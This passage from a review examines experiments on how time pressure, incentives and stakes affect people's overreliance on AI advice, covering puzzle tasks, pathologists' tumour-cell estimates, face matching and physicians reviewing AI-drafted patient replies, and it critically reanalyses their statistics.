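Relying more on the AI was also a reasonable response to the timer. People working alone without a timer did almost as well as the AI, which scored 0.70, but they did much worse with one. Hurried people who saw advice first scored 0.74, only 0.03 less than those who had no timer, and they completed roughly 29 puzzles per session instead of 16. If each puzzle were a patient in a long queue, the hurried group would have given many more patients the best medicine, but would also have given more patients a wrong or second-best one.

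Participants had time to check the advice. Those who received it first took 41 seconds on average, so they typically left about a third of the suggested 60 seconds unused. The timer seems to have mainly prompted them to hurry. But using the remaining seconds would have meant treating fewer aliens.

Some people relied on the AI much more than others, and these differences were fairly stable. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a more reliant and a less reliant half, and the half a person fell into during the first ten minutes predicted their half in the last ten, with or without a timer. Only the less reliant half scored higher than both the AI alone and people working alone. Personality questionnaires, including one on how much people enjoy thinking hard, did not significantly predict which half a person would be in.

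People who relied more on the advice also answered faster, according to the paper. The figures printed as correlations (−0.04 and −0.02) would be far too small to be significant with 138 people, so they are probably regression slopes. Either way, a link between speed and reliance can't show which causes the other.

### The habit outlasted the timer

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues found no significant effect of the timer on overreliance. Each participant worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without a timer, with the starting condition chosen at random. When advice came first, overreliance was 51% without a timer and 56% with one (p = 0.13).

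The reason seems to be that people who had worked with a timer kept up the pace after it was removed. Participants who began without a timer worked differently in their second untimed shift, which came after a timed one, than in their first. In that second untimed shift, they worked much as they did under the timer. The New Mexico students showed a similar carry-over with their aid.

Practice alone does not seem to explain the change, even though the first untimed shift was also the first time these people had done the task. In the larger experiment, people who got advice first and never saw a timer averaged 76 seconds per puzzle over 20 minutes, while the untimed shifts in the earlier experiment averaged 48 seconds.

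The carry-over can also explain why the two results differ. Half of the participants started with a timer, so all of their untimed shifts came after exposure to one. The other half had one of their two untimed shifts before any exposure. Only a quarter of all untimed shifts were therefore free of the timer's influence. If one exposure were enough to remove the difference completely, the earlier experiment would show about a quarter of the true effect. A quarter of 18 points is 4.5, and the observed difference was 5. A quarter of 35 seconds is about 9, which matches the observed difference in time per puzzle. Data this noisy would not usually match so closely, and the unaided group's times differed by more than this explanation predicts. Still, the p-value of 0.13 is poor evidence that time pressure has no effect.

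Carry-over could also mislead a clinic that tests longer appointments. Doctors who are used to rushing might keep signing drafts just as quickly during a short trial, even if doctors who had never been rushed would have used the extra minutes.

### Time to look and time to decide

The timer raised overreliance by 18 points when advice came first and by 8 points when it came second. Under the timer, people who had to answer before seeing the advice overrelied less (44% against 59%, p = 0.04), but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and scored about the same. Without a timer, the order made no significant difference to overreliance, time or score.

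The experiment only weakly supports the idea that answering first protects people from the effects of haste. The gap between the two rises is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way. In the mixture group, overreliance fell slightly under the timer, although that change could easily be due to chance.

Swaroop and colleagues expected the order to matter because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one sees. Moving away from an anchor takes effort, and people in a hurry may stop too soon. They might therefore stick to the AI's advice if they see it first, or to their own answer if they gave one before seeing the advice.

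Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated two periods that a single timer combines. Observation time is how long people have to work on the problem before giving their own answer. Decision time is how long they then have to weigh the AI's suggestion and give a final answer. The participants did spatial reasoning and estimated the number of items in a display.

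People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to decide, which is the opposite of what one would expect if haste always made people rely more on the AI. The effect of shorter observation time depended on the task. People tended to keep their first answers.

Haste plausibly favours whatever answer is already in place, because changing an answer takes time. A person has to read the suggestion, compare it with their own view and decide which is better. With only a few seconds, they keep their own answer. But if they had too little time to form a good answer before seeing the advice, they have more reason to adopt the AI's. That would fit the luggage experiment in which hurrying did not hurt aided performance when the advice came second. It would also explain why the puzzle timer had a modest effect in the advice-second group, since it shortened both the time to form an answer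 and the time to consider the advice, and the two effects could partly cancel.

If this is right, the effect of a deadline depends on whether the doctor sees the AI's draft before or after writing a reply. Rejecting the draft takes effort when the doctor starts from it, but a doctor who has already written a reply must make an effort to accept the AI's version, and a tight limit at that point could lead the doctor to ignore a correct warning about warfarin. Cao and colleagues measured how often people followed the AI's advice, whether or not it was good, so less reliance in their experiment did not necessarily mean fewer mistakes.

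### Does too little at stake explain it?

Participants in the puzzle experiments had little financial reason to check the advice. Swaroop and colleagues paid them $7 regardless of performance, plus $3 for the best performer in each group. In a group of 46, an average participant could expect about seven cents from the bonus. If people check less when little depends on it, the pay may explain some of the 41% overreliance without a timer.

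Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set out this explanation as a simple model. A person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. A rational person who knows how accurate both are will accept the AI's answer if:

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

P(AI) is the probability that the AI is right, and P(H) is the probability that the person would be right without the AI. λ is the effort of solving the problem, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

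Suppose the doctor would be right on 85% of messages and the AI is right on 80%. If a correct reply earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and the effort of writing a reply takes away 2, the doctor should accept any draft with at least a 75% chance of being right. Accepting is rational even though the AI is less accurate than the doctor. If a wrong reply loses 90 points instead, the threshold rises to 83%, and the doctor should write the reply. If a deadline then triples the deduction for effort while the penalty stays at 90, the threshold falls to 79%, and the doctor should go back to accepting drafts.

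The doctor's opinion of the AI is accurate and never changes in this example, so misplaced trust doesn't explain the deference. Time pressure and low stakes both lead to deference by changing the same fraction. The model leaves out the option of checking only the riskiest part of a draft, but it predicts, testably, that raising the stakes should make people defer less.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones under three pay rules. Each person judged 24 reviews, giving an initial answer before seeing the AI's and a final answer afterward. For eight of the reviews, a correct answer earned $0.50. For another eight, a wrong answer also cost $0.80. For the remaining eight, there was no penalty, but participants earned the $0.50 only if they were right within 30 seconds. The AI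 was wrong on half of the reviews in each set. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighted words or a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The paper also reports an average of about 30 seconds per review both with and without the penalty, which is hard to reconcile with those increases. People facing the penalty were no better at resisting wrong advice. It made those who saw ChatGPT's explanations significantly more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI disagreed.

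This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that people defer because little is at stake, since the task gave them almost no way to benefit from taking more care. People working alone were right only slightly more than half the time, and the reviews contained no record or rule to check against. Guessing and following the AI both gave about a 50% chance of being right. In the model, a larger penalty can't make independent work worthwhile if that work doesn't improve the answer. The doctor, by contrast, could settle the question by opening the medication list.

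The measure of resistance to wrong advice was also noisy, because each person saw four wrong recommendations under each pay scheme and would have been right on only about two of them before seeing the advice. The accuracy figures need some caution too, because the paper's table gives the same values for all three kinds of explanation while the text reports a significant difference between them.

The time-limited bonus did more harm. Participants took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, although they could have used all 30 and still earned the money. One wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." With ChatGPT's explanations, hurried participants more often gave up correct answers for wrong advice, but less often took correct advice when their own answer was wrong. Haduong and Smith conclude that time pressure made people rely more on the AI, but more reliance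 would have increased both kinds of switch. The pattern looks more like what the framework by Guo and colleagues calls discrimination loss, in which people follow the AI on the wrong occasions.

A task in which effort could help gives a better test. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose a bone disease in imaginary creatures made of blocks. They had learned the symptoms in a tutorial and could keep a copy of it. Everyone judged 40 images alone and then again with an AI that was wrong on 12 of them. One group expected a bonus of up to £1.50 and heard that the disease was mild. The other heard that it was life-threatening and expected £4.50, which they would start to lose if their accuracy fell below 90%. (Everyone got the £4.50 in the end.)

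The high-stakes group took longer to decide with the AI but was no more accurate, and it followed the AI's wrong diagnoses significantly more often. Higher stakes therefore increased overreliance, although the two groups rated their trust in the AI about the same. The groups had only 24 and 28 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a case were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed. According to the abstract, people in the high-stakes group deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took. But the paper's estimates suggest that the benefit of taking longer disappeared, since the two coefficients almost exactly cancel out. Johnson suggests that people who could not confirm their own judgement may have deferred under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility. Similarly, a worried doctor might spend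 a minute rereading the ibuprofen draft and feel safer agreeing with it, even though the answer was in the record.

Other evidence suggests that money can reduce reliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often. In one of its studies, they also gave more correct answers when advice was available, but they were still less willing to admit ignorance than people were without AI.

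Holstein and colleagues got a much larger change by paying for independent work instead of raising the penalty for mistakes. They gave 180 people five minutes to label 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's label and confidence for each photograph, then either accepted the label or chose one themselves. One group earned six pence for every correct label. A second group earned three pence for every correct label, plus another three if they had chosen it themselves. The third group earned three pence for every correct label, plus another six if they had chosen it themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

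People who earned the flat six pence accepted the AI's label without trying the problem 51% of the time. The rate was 13% with the bonus on every photograph and 20% with the targeted bonus. All three groups had the same AI and the same time limit, so the difference came from the pay. Incentives can therefore cause reliance independently of trust or available time, even if a deadline strengthens their effect.

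Some people only appeared to work more independently. With the bonus on every photograph, people often chose to "solve" the problem and then gave the AI's label anyway. A few admitted doing this for the money, although others may have reached the same answer themselves. Overall accuracy was 64% with no bonus, 63% with the general bonus and 65% with the targeted one. On the photographs where people were better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, while the general bonus slightly lowered it. The targeted bonus also made the work more mentally demanding. People who had it completed about 24 photographs in the five minutes, compared with 25 with no bonus and 27 with the general one.

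## Tumour cell estimates and face matching: more reliance, but more accepted errors?

The timer in the alien puzzles led people to follow more of the AI's bad recommendations. Two experiments on judging images also found that people relied more on an AI when hurried, but neither established that they accepted its mistakes more often. In one, pathology experts estimated tumour cells with help from a working AI, and in the other, untrained people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. Both experiments had few cases of wrong advice. The measures of reliance they used also tend to rise when people's own first judgements get worse, even if people's attitude to the AI stays the same.

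### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the tumour-cell experiment, and Rosbach and colleagues extended the analysis in 2026. Of the 28 experts, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and later with the AI's figure on screen. Laboratories need this percentage before genetic testing. If a pathologist overestimates it, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation.

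The AI was very accurate on about half of the images. On the rest, its estimates were too high or too low by varying amounts. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, and most of the test images came from other collections.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same data to study a different bias, explains why half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The researchers calculated that a person needs about seven seconds to enter an estimate, but people who tried out the task found that too short. The researchers then chose ten seconds, the average time that the fastest of these testers took per image. The page blurred the tissue image and the AI's panel after seven and a half seconds, but experts could still submit an answer after the countdown ended. The limit therefore mainly restricted how long experts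 could look, and it was probably tight for most of them.

The time conditions were well balanced. The researchers split the images into two sets of ten, matched for tumour content, staining problems, source and the direction of the AI's errors. They then randomly assigned experts to four groups that differed in which set and which time condition came first. Some experts therefore saw a given set with the timer and others without it, so a set with worse AI errors would affect both conditions equally if the groups were equal in size. Experts also had the same time limit for an image in both rounds, so each hurried estimate with the AI can be compared with a hurried estimate without it.

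| Measure | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Correct first estimates overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Reliance on the AI (normalised weight, 0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Weight of the AI's figure in a regression | 0.41 | 0.48 |

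Overall, the AI reduced the experts' average error by 1.8 points without the timer and 3.1 points with it, but the difference between these reductions was not significant (p = 0.46). The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the test treated each expert's four averages as if they came from four different people, which would make a real difference harder to detect.

### Did hurrying lead to more reversals?

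Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate in 38 of the 560 aided assessments, or about 7%: 19 with the timer and 19 without. If each assessment is independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points either way, so the timer could still have raised the frequency from 7% to 11% or lowered it to 3%.

Experts may also have been easier to mislead with the timer, even though the number of reversals was the same. Wrong advice can only reverse a correct estimate if the expert made one, and first estimates were less accurate with the timer. If, on images where the AI was wrong, experts made 60 correct first estimates without the timer and 50 with it, 19 reversals would be 32% of the opportunities without the timer and 38% with it. The published papers do not give the actual numbers of correct first estimates on these images, but Rosbach and colleagues have released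 the data needed to count them.

The reversals may also have come from only a few images. "Wrong" means that the AI's figure was on the wrong side of 25%, and the papers do not report how many of the 20 images had wrong figures. Each image could produce at most 28 reversals, one per expert, so at least two images must have had wrong figures. If only four or five did, another set of images could have given quite different results.

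### How many reversals would happen without the AI?

Some of these reversals may reflect people giving a different estimate when they see the same image again. Kazdal, Rempel and colleagues (2021) measured this inconsistency without any AI advice in *Conventional and semi-automatic histopathological analysis of tumor cell content*. They asked 19 people, 14 of them pathologists or pathologists in training, to estimate tumour cells in images of lung cancer. Some images appeared twice, rotated by 180 degrees the second time. With the same type of stain as in the 28-expert study, the two estimates differed by 10.1 percentage points on average.

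Differences of that size could produce many reversals. If they follow a normal curve, an expert who first answers 20% has about a 35% chance of answering 25% or more on a second look. An expert who first answers 10% has about a 12% chance, while one who first answers 60% will almost never drop below 25%.

Suppose the AI was wrong and the first estimate was right in 100 aided assessments. If those first estimates were all 15 points from the threshold, about 12 of the 38 reversals would have happened anyway. If they were all five points from it, about 35 would have. Real estimates would be more spread out, but many were probably close to the 25% threshold, because near it even a small AI error ends up on the wrong side.

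Rosbach and colleagues conclude that errors of this kind were unlikely without the AI. The results of Kazdal and colleagues make that doubtful for estimates near the threshold. Those results are only a rough guide because the tissue was different, five of the participants were not pathologists, and estimates may vary less when there are few tumour cells. The board-certified pathologists gave exactly the same answer both times in 35% of cases.

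Even without a second unaided reading, counting how often experts crossed the threshold away from the AI's answer in the existing data would provide a rough check. If they did so nearly as often as they crossed towards it, relative to the opportunities for each, most of the reversals would be ordinary inconsistency. The same count could show whether the timer made experts less consistent, which would add reversals unrelated to automation bias.

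### Frequency and severity

The frequency of automation bias is how often wrong advice leads to a wrong answer, and its severity is how bad that answer is. The prescribing experiment mostly measured frequency, because students either followed a false alert or did not. An estimate, however, can be wrong by a little or a lot. If the true figure is 20% and wrong advice moves one expert to 28% and another to 60%, each counts as one reversal, but the second error is five times as large.

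In the overturned cases, the average error was 8.4 points larger with the timer. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases. A rough calculation from the reported standard deviations gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The timer might have made these errors anywhere from slightly smaller to about 21 points larger.

Rosbach and colleagues suggest that greater reliance on the AI explains the larger errors. In the overturned cases, the reliance score was 0.58 without the timer and 0.65 with it. But if the AI's figure was 50 points from the expert's first estimate, an increase of 0.07 would move the final estimate by only 3.5 points. To move it by 8.4 points, the AI's figure would have to be 120 points away, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. Most of the increase in error must therefore have another cause, such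 as worse AI errors or worse first estimates among the timed cases. With 19 cases in each condition, this could easily be chance.

Whether the severity of an error matters depends on how the laboratory uses the estimate. If it only checks whether a sample exceeds 25%, estimates of 28% and 60% lead to the same decision. However, laboratories also use the percentage to interpret the test, because the share of tumour cells affects how often a mutation should appear in the results. A larger error could therefore do more harm even if the test goes ahead either way.

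### Did hurried experts rely more on the AI?

The reliance score rose from 0.48 without the timer to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.017). The two earlier papers give 0.49 and 0.55.

The level of these scores is hard to interpret, because experts who ignored the AI completely could still average 0.5. This would happen if the first estimate, the second estimate and the AI's figure were all equally accurate, with unrelated errors, since the second estimate would then be as close to the AI's figure as to the first estimate, on average. Equal accuracy is plausible, because the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234. Unrelated errors are less realistic, because experts probably repeat some of their own mistakes, which would pull the score below 0.5 if they ignored the AI. The AI therefore probably did influence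 them, but by less than a score of about 0.5 suggests.

The regression has a similar problem, because the first estimate, the AI's figure and a second look at the image all contain information about the true percentage. If the experts ignored the AI and all errors were unrelated, the regression would still give it this weight:

Weight of the AI = (1/a²) / (1/t² + 1/h² + 1/a²)

Here t is the standard deviation of the true percentages across images, h is that of the errors in the first estimates and a is that of the AI's errors. With invented values of 25 for t and 15 for both h and a, the AI and the first estimate each get a weight of 0.42. The average error of first estimates rose by 13% with the timer. If h rises by the same proportion, the AI's weight rises to 0.47 and the first estimate's falls to 0.37.

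In the experiment, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the first estimate's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Less accurate first estimates could therefore account for much of the change, because a hurried estimate is a poorer guide to what the same person will say two weeks later. With the same invented values, though, the reliance score would rise by only about 0.01. It actually rose by 0.06, which is better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI.

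Rosbach and colleagues also compared good and bad advice. Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have recognised good advice, but an expert who simply looked at the image again would also tend to end up nearer to the more accurate figure.

Differences in experience may have mattered more than the timer. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, so the most experienced group would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced, three times the effect of the timer. However, only two participants had less than five years' experience. The experts rated their confidence in their aided estimates at 3.65 out of 5 without the timer and 3.63 with it, so if they did rely more on the AI when hurried, it was not because they felt much less sure of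 their answers.

The 7% also leaves out cases in which the expert was already wrong and the AI reinforced the mistake. Rosbach and colleagues examined these as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. When the AI made an error similar to the expert's own, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, compared with 0.43 when it was far from the expert's. But the 0.60 is imprecise, because a regression can't easily separate the effects of two similar estimates.

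They expected time pressure to strengthen this bias, but it seemed to weaken it. Without the timer, experts whose first estimates were further from the AI's figure also tended to end up further from it, and this link was weaker with the timer. The link would also weaken if hurried experts simply moved further towards the AI's figure, whether or not it was close to their first estimates.

### Faces that disappeared before the advice

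Hua and colleagues tested 129 people recruited online from the general population. Participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. Ten seconds was probably ample, since people typically take five or six seconds to compare two faces without time pressure.

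The system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs (92.3%), and the researchers told participants so. Each viewing time had 26 pairs, and the system was wrong on two of them. The researchers rotated the sets of pairs among the viewing times, so harder faces or worse errors should not explain the differences between viewing times.

| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Answers switched | Switches per 100 wrong first answers |
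|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 46 |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 49 |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 48 |

(The accuracy of first answers follows from the published averages, and the last column is calculated from the others.)

People switched significantly more often after seeing the faces for two seconds than after ten. But as Hua and colleagues point out, their first answers were also worse after two seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch. Because the system was nearly always right, the number of wrong first answers roughly matches the number of disagreements. People switched about 46 times per 100 wrong first answers with ten seconds and 48 times with two. If the rate had stayed at 46, they would still have switched on about 17% of the two-second pairs. On this estimate, extra disagreements explain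 around three-quarters of the rise in switching, and there is little sign that hurried people were more likely to switch when they disagreed.

### Two wrong answers at each viewing time

Accepted errors are harder to compare because each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice at each viewing time. The wrong advice lowered accuracy in relative terms by 31.1% with ten seconds, 45.3% with five and 44.4% with two, but the difference between the conditions was not significant (p = 0.29).

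Those percentages can make the difference look larger than it was. A fall of 31% from a starting accuracy of 50% is about 16 points, and a fall of 44% from 39% is about 17 points. (The starting figures are invented, but first answers probably were less accurate when people had less time.)

Across all three viewing times, people switched to the system's wrong answer on 138 of 774 occasions, or 18%, which is a reasonable estimate of how many errors the advice added. Each viewing time had 258 such trials, so the difference between any two viewing times has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a one-third increase in automation bias.

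The advice did not cause most of the wrong final answers on these pairs. The reported figures imply that people's first answers were right on only about 44% of the pairs, which is worse than guessing, probably because the researchers chose pairs on which a real recognition algorithm had come closest to making a mistake. In their final answers, people agreed with the system's error about three-quarters of the time, but more than half the time they had made the same error before seeing its answer. Reporting an overreliance rate of about 75% would therefore greatly exaggerate the automation bias.

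People were also poor at telling good advice from bad. When their first answer was a guess, they switched to match the system on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of those it got wrong. When they were "definitely" sure, they switched on 6.7% in both cases. They seem to have decided whether to defer mainly by how confident they were, which is sensible when a system is nearly always right but does not help them catch its rare mistakes.

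Participants deferred to the system too little to maximise overall accuracy. Someone who always accepted its answer would have been right on 92.3% of pairs, well above participants' final accuracy at any viewing time. But that person would have caught none of the system's errors, and catching them is the reason for having a human reviewer.

Hua and colleagues also disclose an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces. The results pointed the same way but were not significant despite a large sample. The researchers suspect that people did too well on their own to need much help. This is plausible, but the non-significant result is still a reason to repeat the later experiment.

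### Deferring and checking

The faces disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants had to rely on memory for their final answer, though they could take as long as they liked over it. The experiment therefore measures how much people defer to the system after a good or a poor look at the faces, not whether more time would have made them more willing to check. A passport officer who gets an unexpected result can look at the traveller again, and a study that allowed this might find a larger or smaller effect of time pressure.

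In the terms used by Cao and colleagues, Hua and colleagues shortened the observation time and left the decision time unlimited. The tumour-cell experiment shortened both, because the AI's estimate and the image appeared together. The pathologists could check the estimate against the image and turn on coloured dots marking the cells the AI had counted as tumour cells. But everything blurred after seven and a half seconds, so few pathologists can have checked many of these cells.

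The difference in tasks may be one reason why neither experiment found the rise in accepted errors that Swaroop and colleagues reported. Their alien puzzles had definite answers that people could work out from the rules, so rushing could make people skip a check that would have exposed the mistake. Estimating tumour cells and comparing faces are quick visual judgements, and a longer look does not always settle them. The doctor with the ibuprofen draft is more like the puzzle solver, since one look at the medication list would reveal the warfarin. But the comparison between the studies is uncertain, because Swaroop and colleagues did not subtract the mistakes that hurried people would have made without the AI.

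Both image experiments support the claim that time pressure makes people's own judgements worse. They give weaker support to the claim that it makes people defer more to an AI, for which the best evidence is the reliance score in the tumour-cell study. They are too small to rule out either a meaningful increase in accepted errors or no increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reversals from 7% to 10%, a study like the pathology experiment would need about 1,350 aided estimates with the timer and as many without. With ten images per expert in each condition, that means about 135 experts instead of 28.

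## AI-drafted replies to patients: missed errors without a time comparison

The experiment closest to the ibuprofen case is a simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues, published in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors, and at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each one. The published accounts describe no comparison between physicians with more and less time, so the simulation does not explain why they missed the errors.

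### Eighteen messages, four bad drafts

The physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each reviewed and edited 18 draft replies to common questions from a patient portal, the secure website where patients write to their doctors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

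Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors, according to a synopsis by the medical reference service epocrates. Seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent the faulty draft unchanged. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one physician corrected all four.

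These figures imply that between four and eight physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. Editing a draft does not necessarily mean checking it, because a doctor can soften a sentence or change a greeting without comparing the draft with anything else.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy and 80% said they reduced mental workload. Three-quarters thought they were safe to use.

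### What each explanation predicts

Biro and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including automation bias, burnout and workload. They also mention "functional fixedness", meaning failing to see another diagnosis once the draft offers a plausible one. They think that because most of the drafts were fine, the physicians may have become less vigilant, which would be complacency.

Medical Economics and PcMED Project don't mention a time limit, a record of time spent per message, or a comparison group that worked without AI drafts. Without these, the data can test very few of the predictions that would separate automation bias from workload and time pressure.

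| Explanation | Prediction | Could the simulation test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | Physicians who trust the drafts more miss more errors, even with ample time | Barely, since 18 of 20 called the drafts trustworthy |
| Complacency | Physicians miss more errors after a long run of good drafts | Only if the order of the messages varied |
| Lack of time | Physicians miss fewer errors when they have longer | Not without a second time limit |
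| Heavy workload | Physicians miss more errors when they have other tasks | Not unless some had other tasks and some did not |
| Saving effort | Physicians miss fewer errors when checking is easier or better rewarded | Not without changing the effort or the reward |
| Lack of knowledge | Physicians make the same mistakes without a draft | Not without an unaided arm |

The trust ratings can't show whether misplaced trust caused the missed errors. All but two physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and two people are too few for a comparison, even if both had caught every error. The workload ratings don't settle the question either, because drafts may reduce mental work by saving typing or because the physician stops checking. The prescribing students who missed dangers also reported less mental load.

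Physicians missed each of the four errors at a similar rate, between 65% and 75%. This is a slight hint that lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Spotting a misspelled medicine mostly takes attention, whereas spotting outdated vaccination advice takes current knowledge, so if lack of knowledge had caused most of the misses, physicians should have done much better on the spelling. With only 20 physicians, though, the margin of error on the difference between two of these rates could be as much as 30 percentage points.

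Similar miss rates could also reflect very different amounts of automation bias. A physician writing alone would almost never make that spelling mistake, so nearly all of those misses would be extra errors caused by the draft. But many physicians might give outdated vaccination advice without a draft, in which case the draft caused far fewer extra errors.

### Studies that supply a missing part

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) compared AI-drafted replies with unaided ones in *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*. Six oncologists in Boston each answered 26 invented messages from cancer patients, then edited replies that the language model GPT-4 had drafted to 26 others. As a group, they covered the same 100 cases in both stages. Nobody told them where the drafts came from, and they thought a human had written 31% of the drafts.

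The drafts strongly influenced what the oncologists sent. Replies they wrote alone averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies contained similar kinds of content to the drafts, with more advice on managing symptoms at home and fewer direct clinical actions than the replies the oncologists wrote alone. Two oncologists answering the same message also agreed more about what to include when both started from the draft. Their agreement was 0.52 with the draft and 0.10 without it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

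These differences are not necessarily errors. An oncologist may keep five tips for coping with fatigue because they are good and would have taken too long to write. But an oncologist who would have asked a patient to come in may not do so because the draft didn't, and this could harm the patient. Chen and colleagues planted no errors and did not grade the final replies for correctness, so their study cannot show how often each of these happened.

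The oncologists did notice some problems, since they made heavier edits to drafts that they rated as more harmful. But they could not rate mistakes they had not noticed, so this is weak evidence about the errors they missed. The study also reports no time limit and no timings. The finding that drafts improved efficiency in 77% of cases is based on the oncologists' own opinion.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, the researchers in a randomised trial in Pakistan planted errors in the AI's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,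 compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That gap appears to be an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the loss on those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT's advice.

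However, the trial has no group working without AI. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the control group also receives AI recommendations, but without the deliberate errors. The gap between the groups therefore combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and only the harm is automation bias. Both groups had the same 75 minutes, so a difference in time limits cannot explain the gap. But because the trial used only one time limit, it cannot show whether wrong advice would have done less harm if the physicians had had more time.

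An American trial suggests that good advice may help only a little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour for up to six cases, either with a language model or with conventional resources only. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. Yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it must have left much of its good advice unused. The ready-made recommendations in the Pakistani trial may have helped more.

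Goh and colleagues also found no significant difference in the time physicians spent per case, which averaged 519 seconds with the model and 565 seconds without it. At 565 seconds each, six cases would take almost the whole hour, so the time limit may have held down the times.

| Study | Deliberate or known errors | Unaided comparison | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 drafts | None reported | None reported |
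| Chen and colleagues | None planted | Yes | None reported |
| Akhtar and colleagues | 3 of 6 recommendations in one group | No | Fixed |
| Goh and colleagues | None reported | Yes | Fixed limit, time recorded |

None of the four studies is reported to have varied the time available. Combining their results would not provide a time comparison, because the tasks, the doctors and the AI's output differ between studies.

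### Faster replies and smaller edits

Hospitals that already use drafts can measure how quickly staff reply. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) analysed computer logs from 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system. When staff saw a draft, they started from it 19.4% of the time. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a total of more than 55,000 messages and a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft, about 7% shorter than the 355 seconds from scratch.

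Staff decided when to use a draft, and may have used drafts mainly for easy messages that they would have answered quickly anyway. Another study of drafted replies, *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), provides some evidence of this kind of selection. Its automated checker flagged 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts clinicians used and 0.69 in the rest.

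Even if the drafts did cause the saving, the total time does not show what people stopped doing. Replying involves reading the message, checking the record and writing, and a draft adds more reading. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports the researchers' estimate that reading the draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. The table uses that estimate and the two medians, but the other figures are invented.

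| Seconds spent | No draft | Draft, full check | Draft, brief check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the message | 40 | 40 | 40 |
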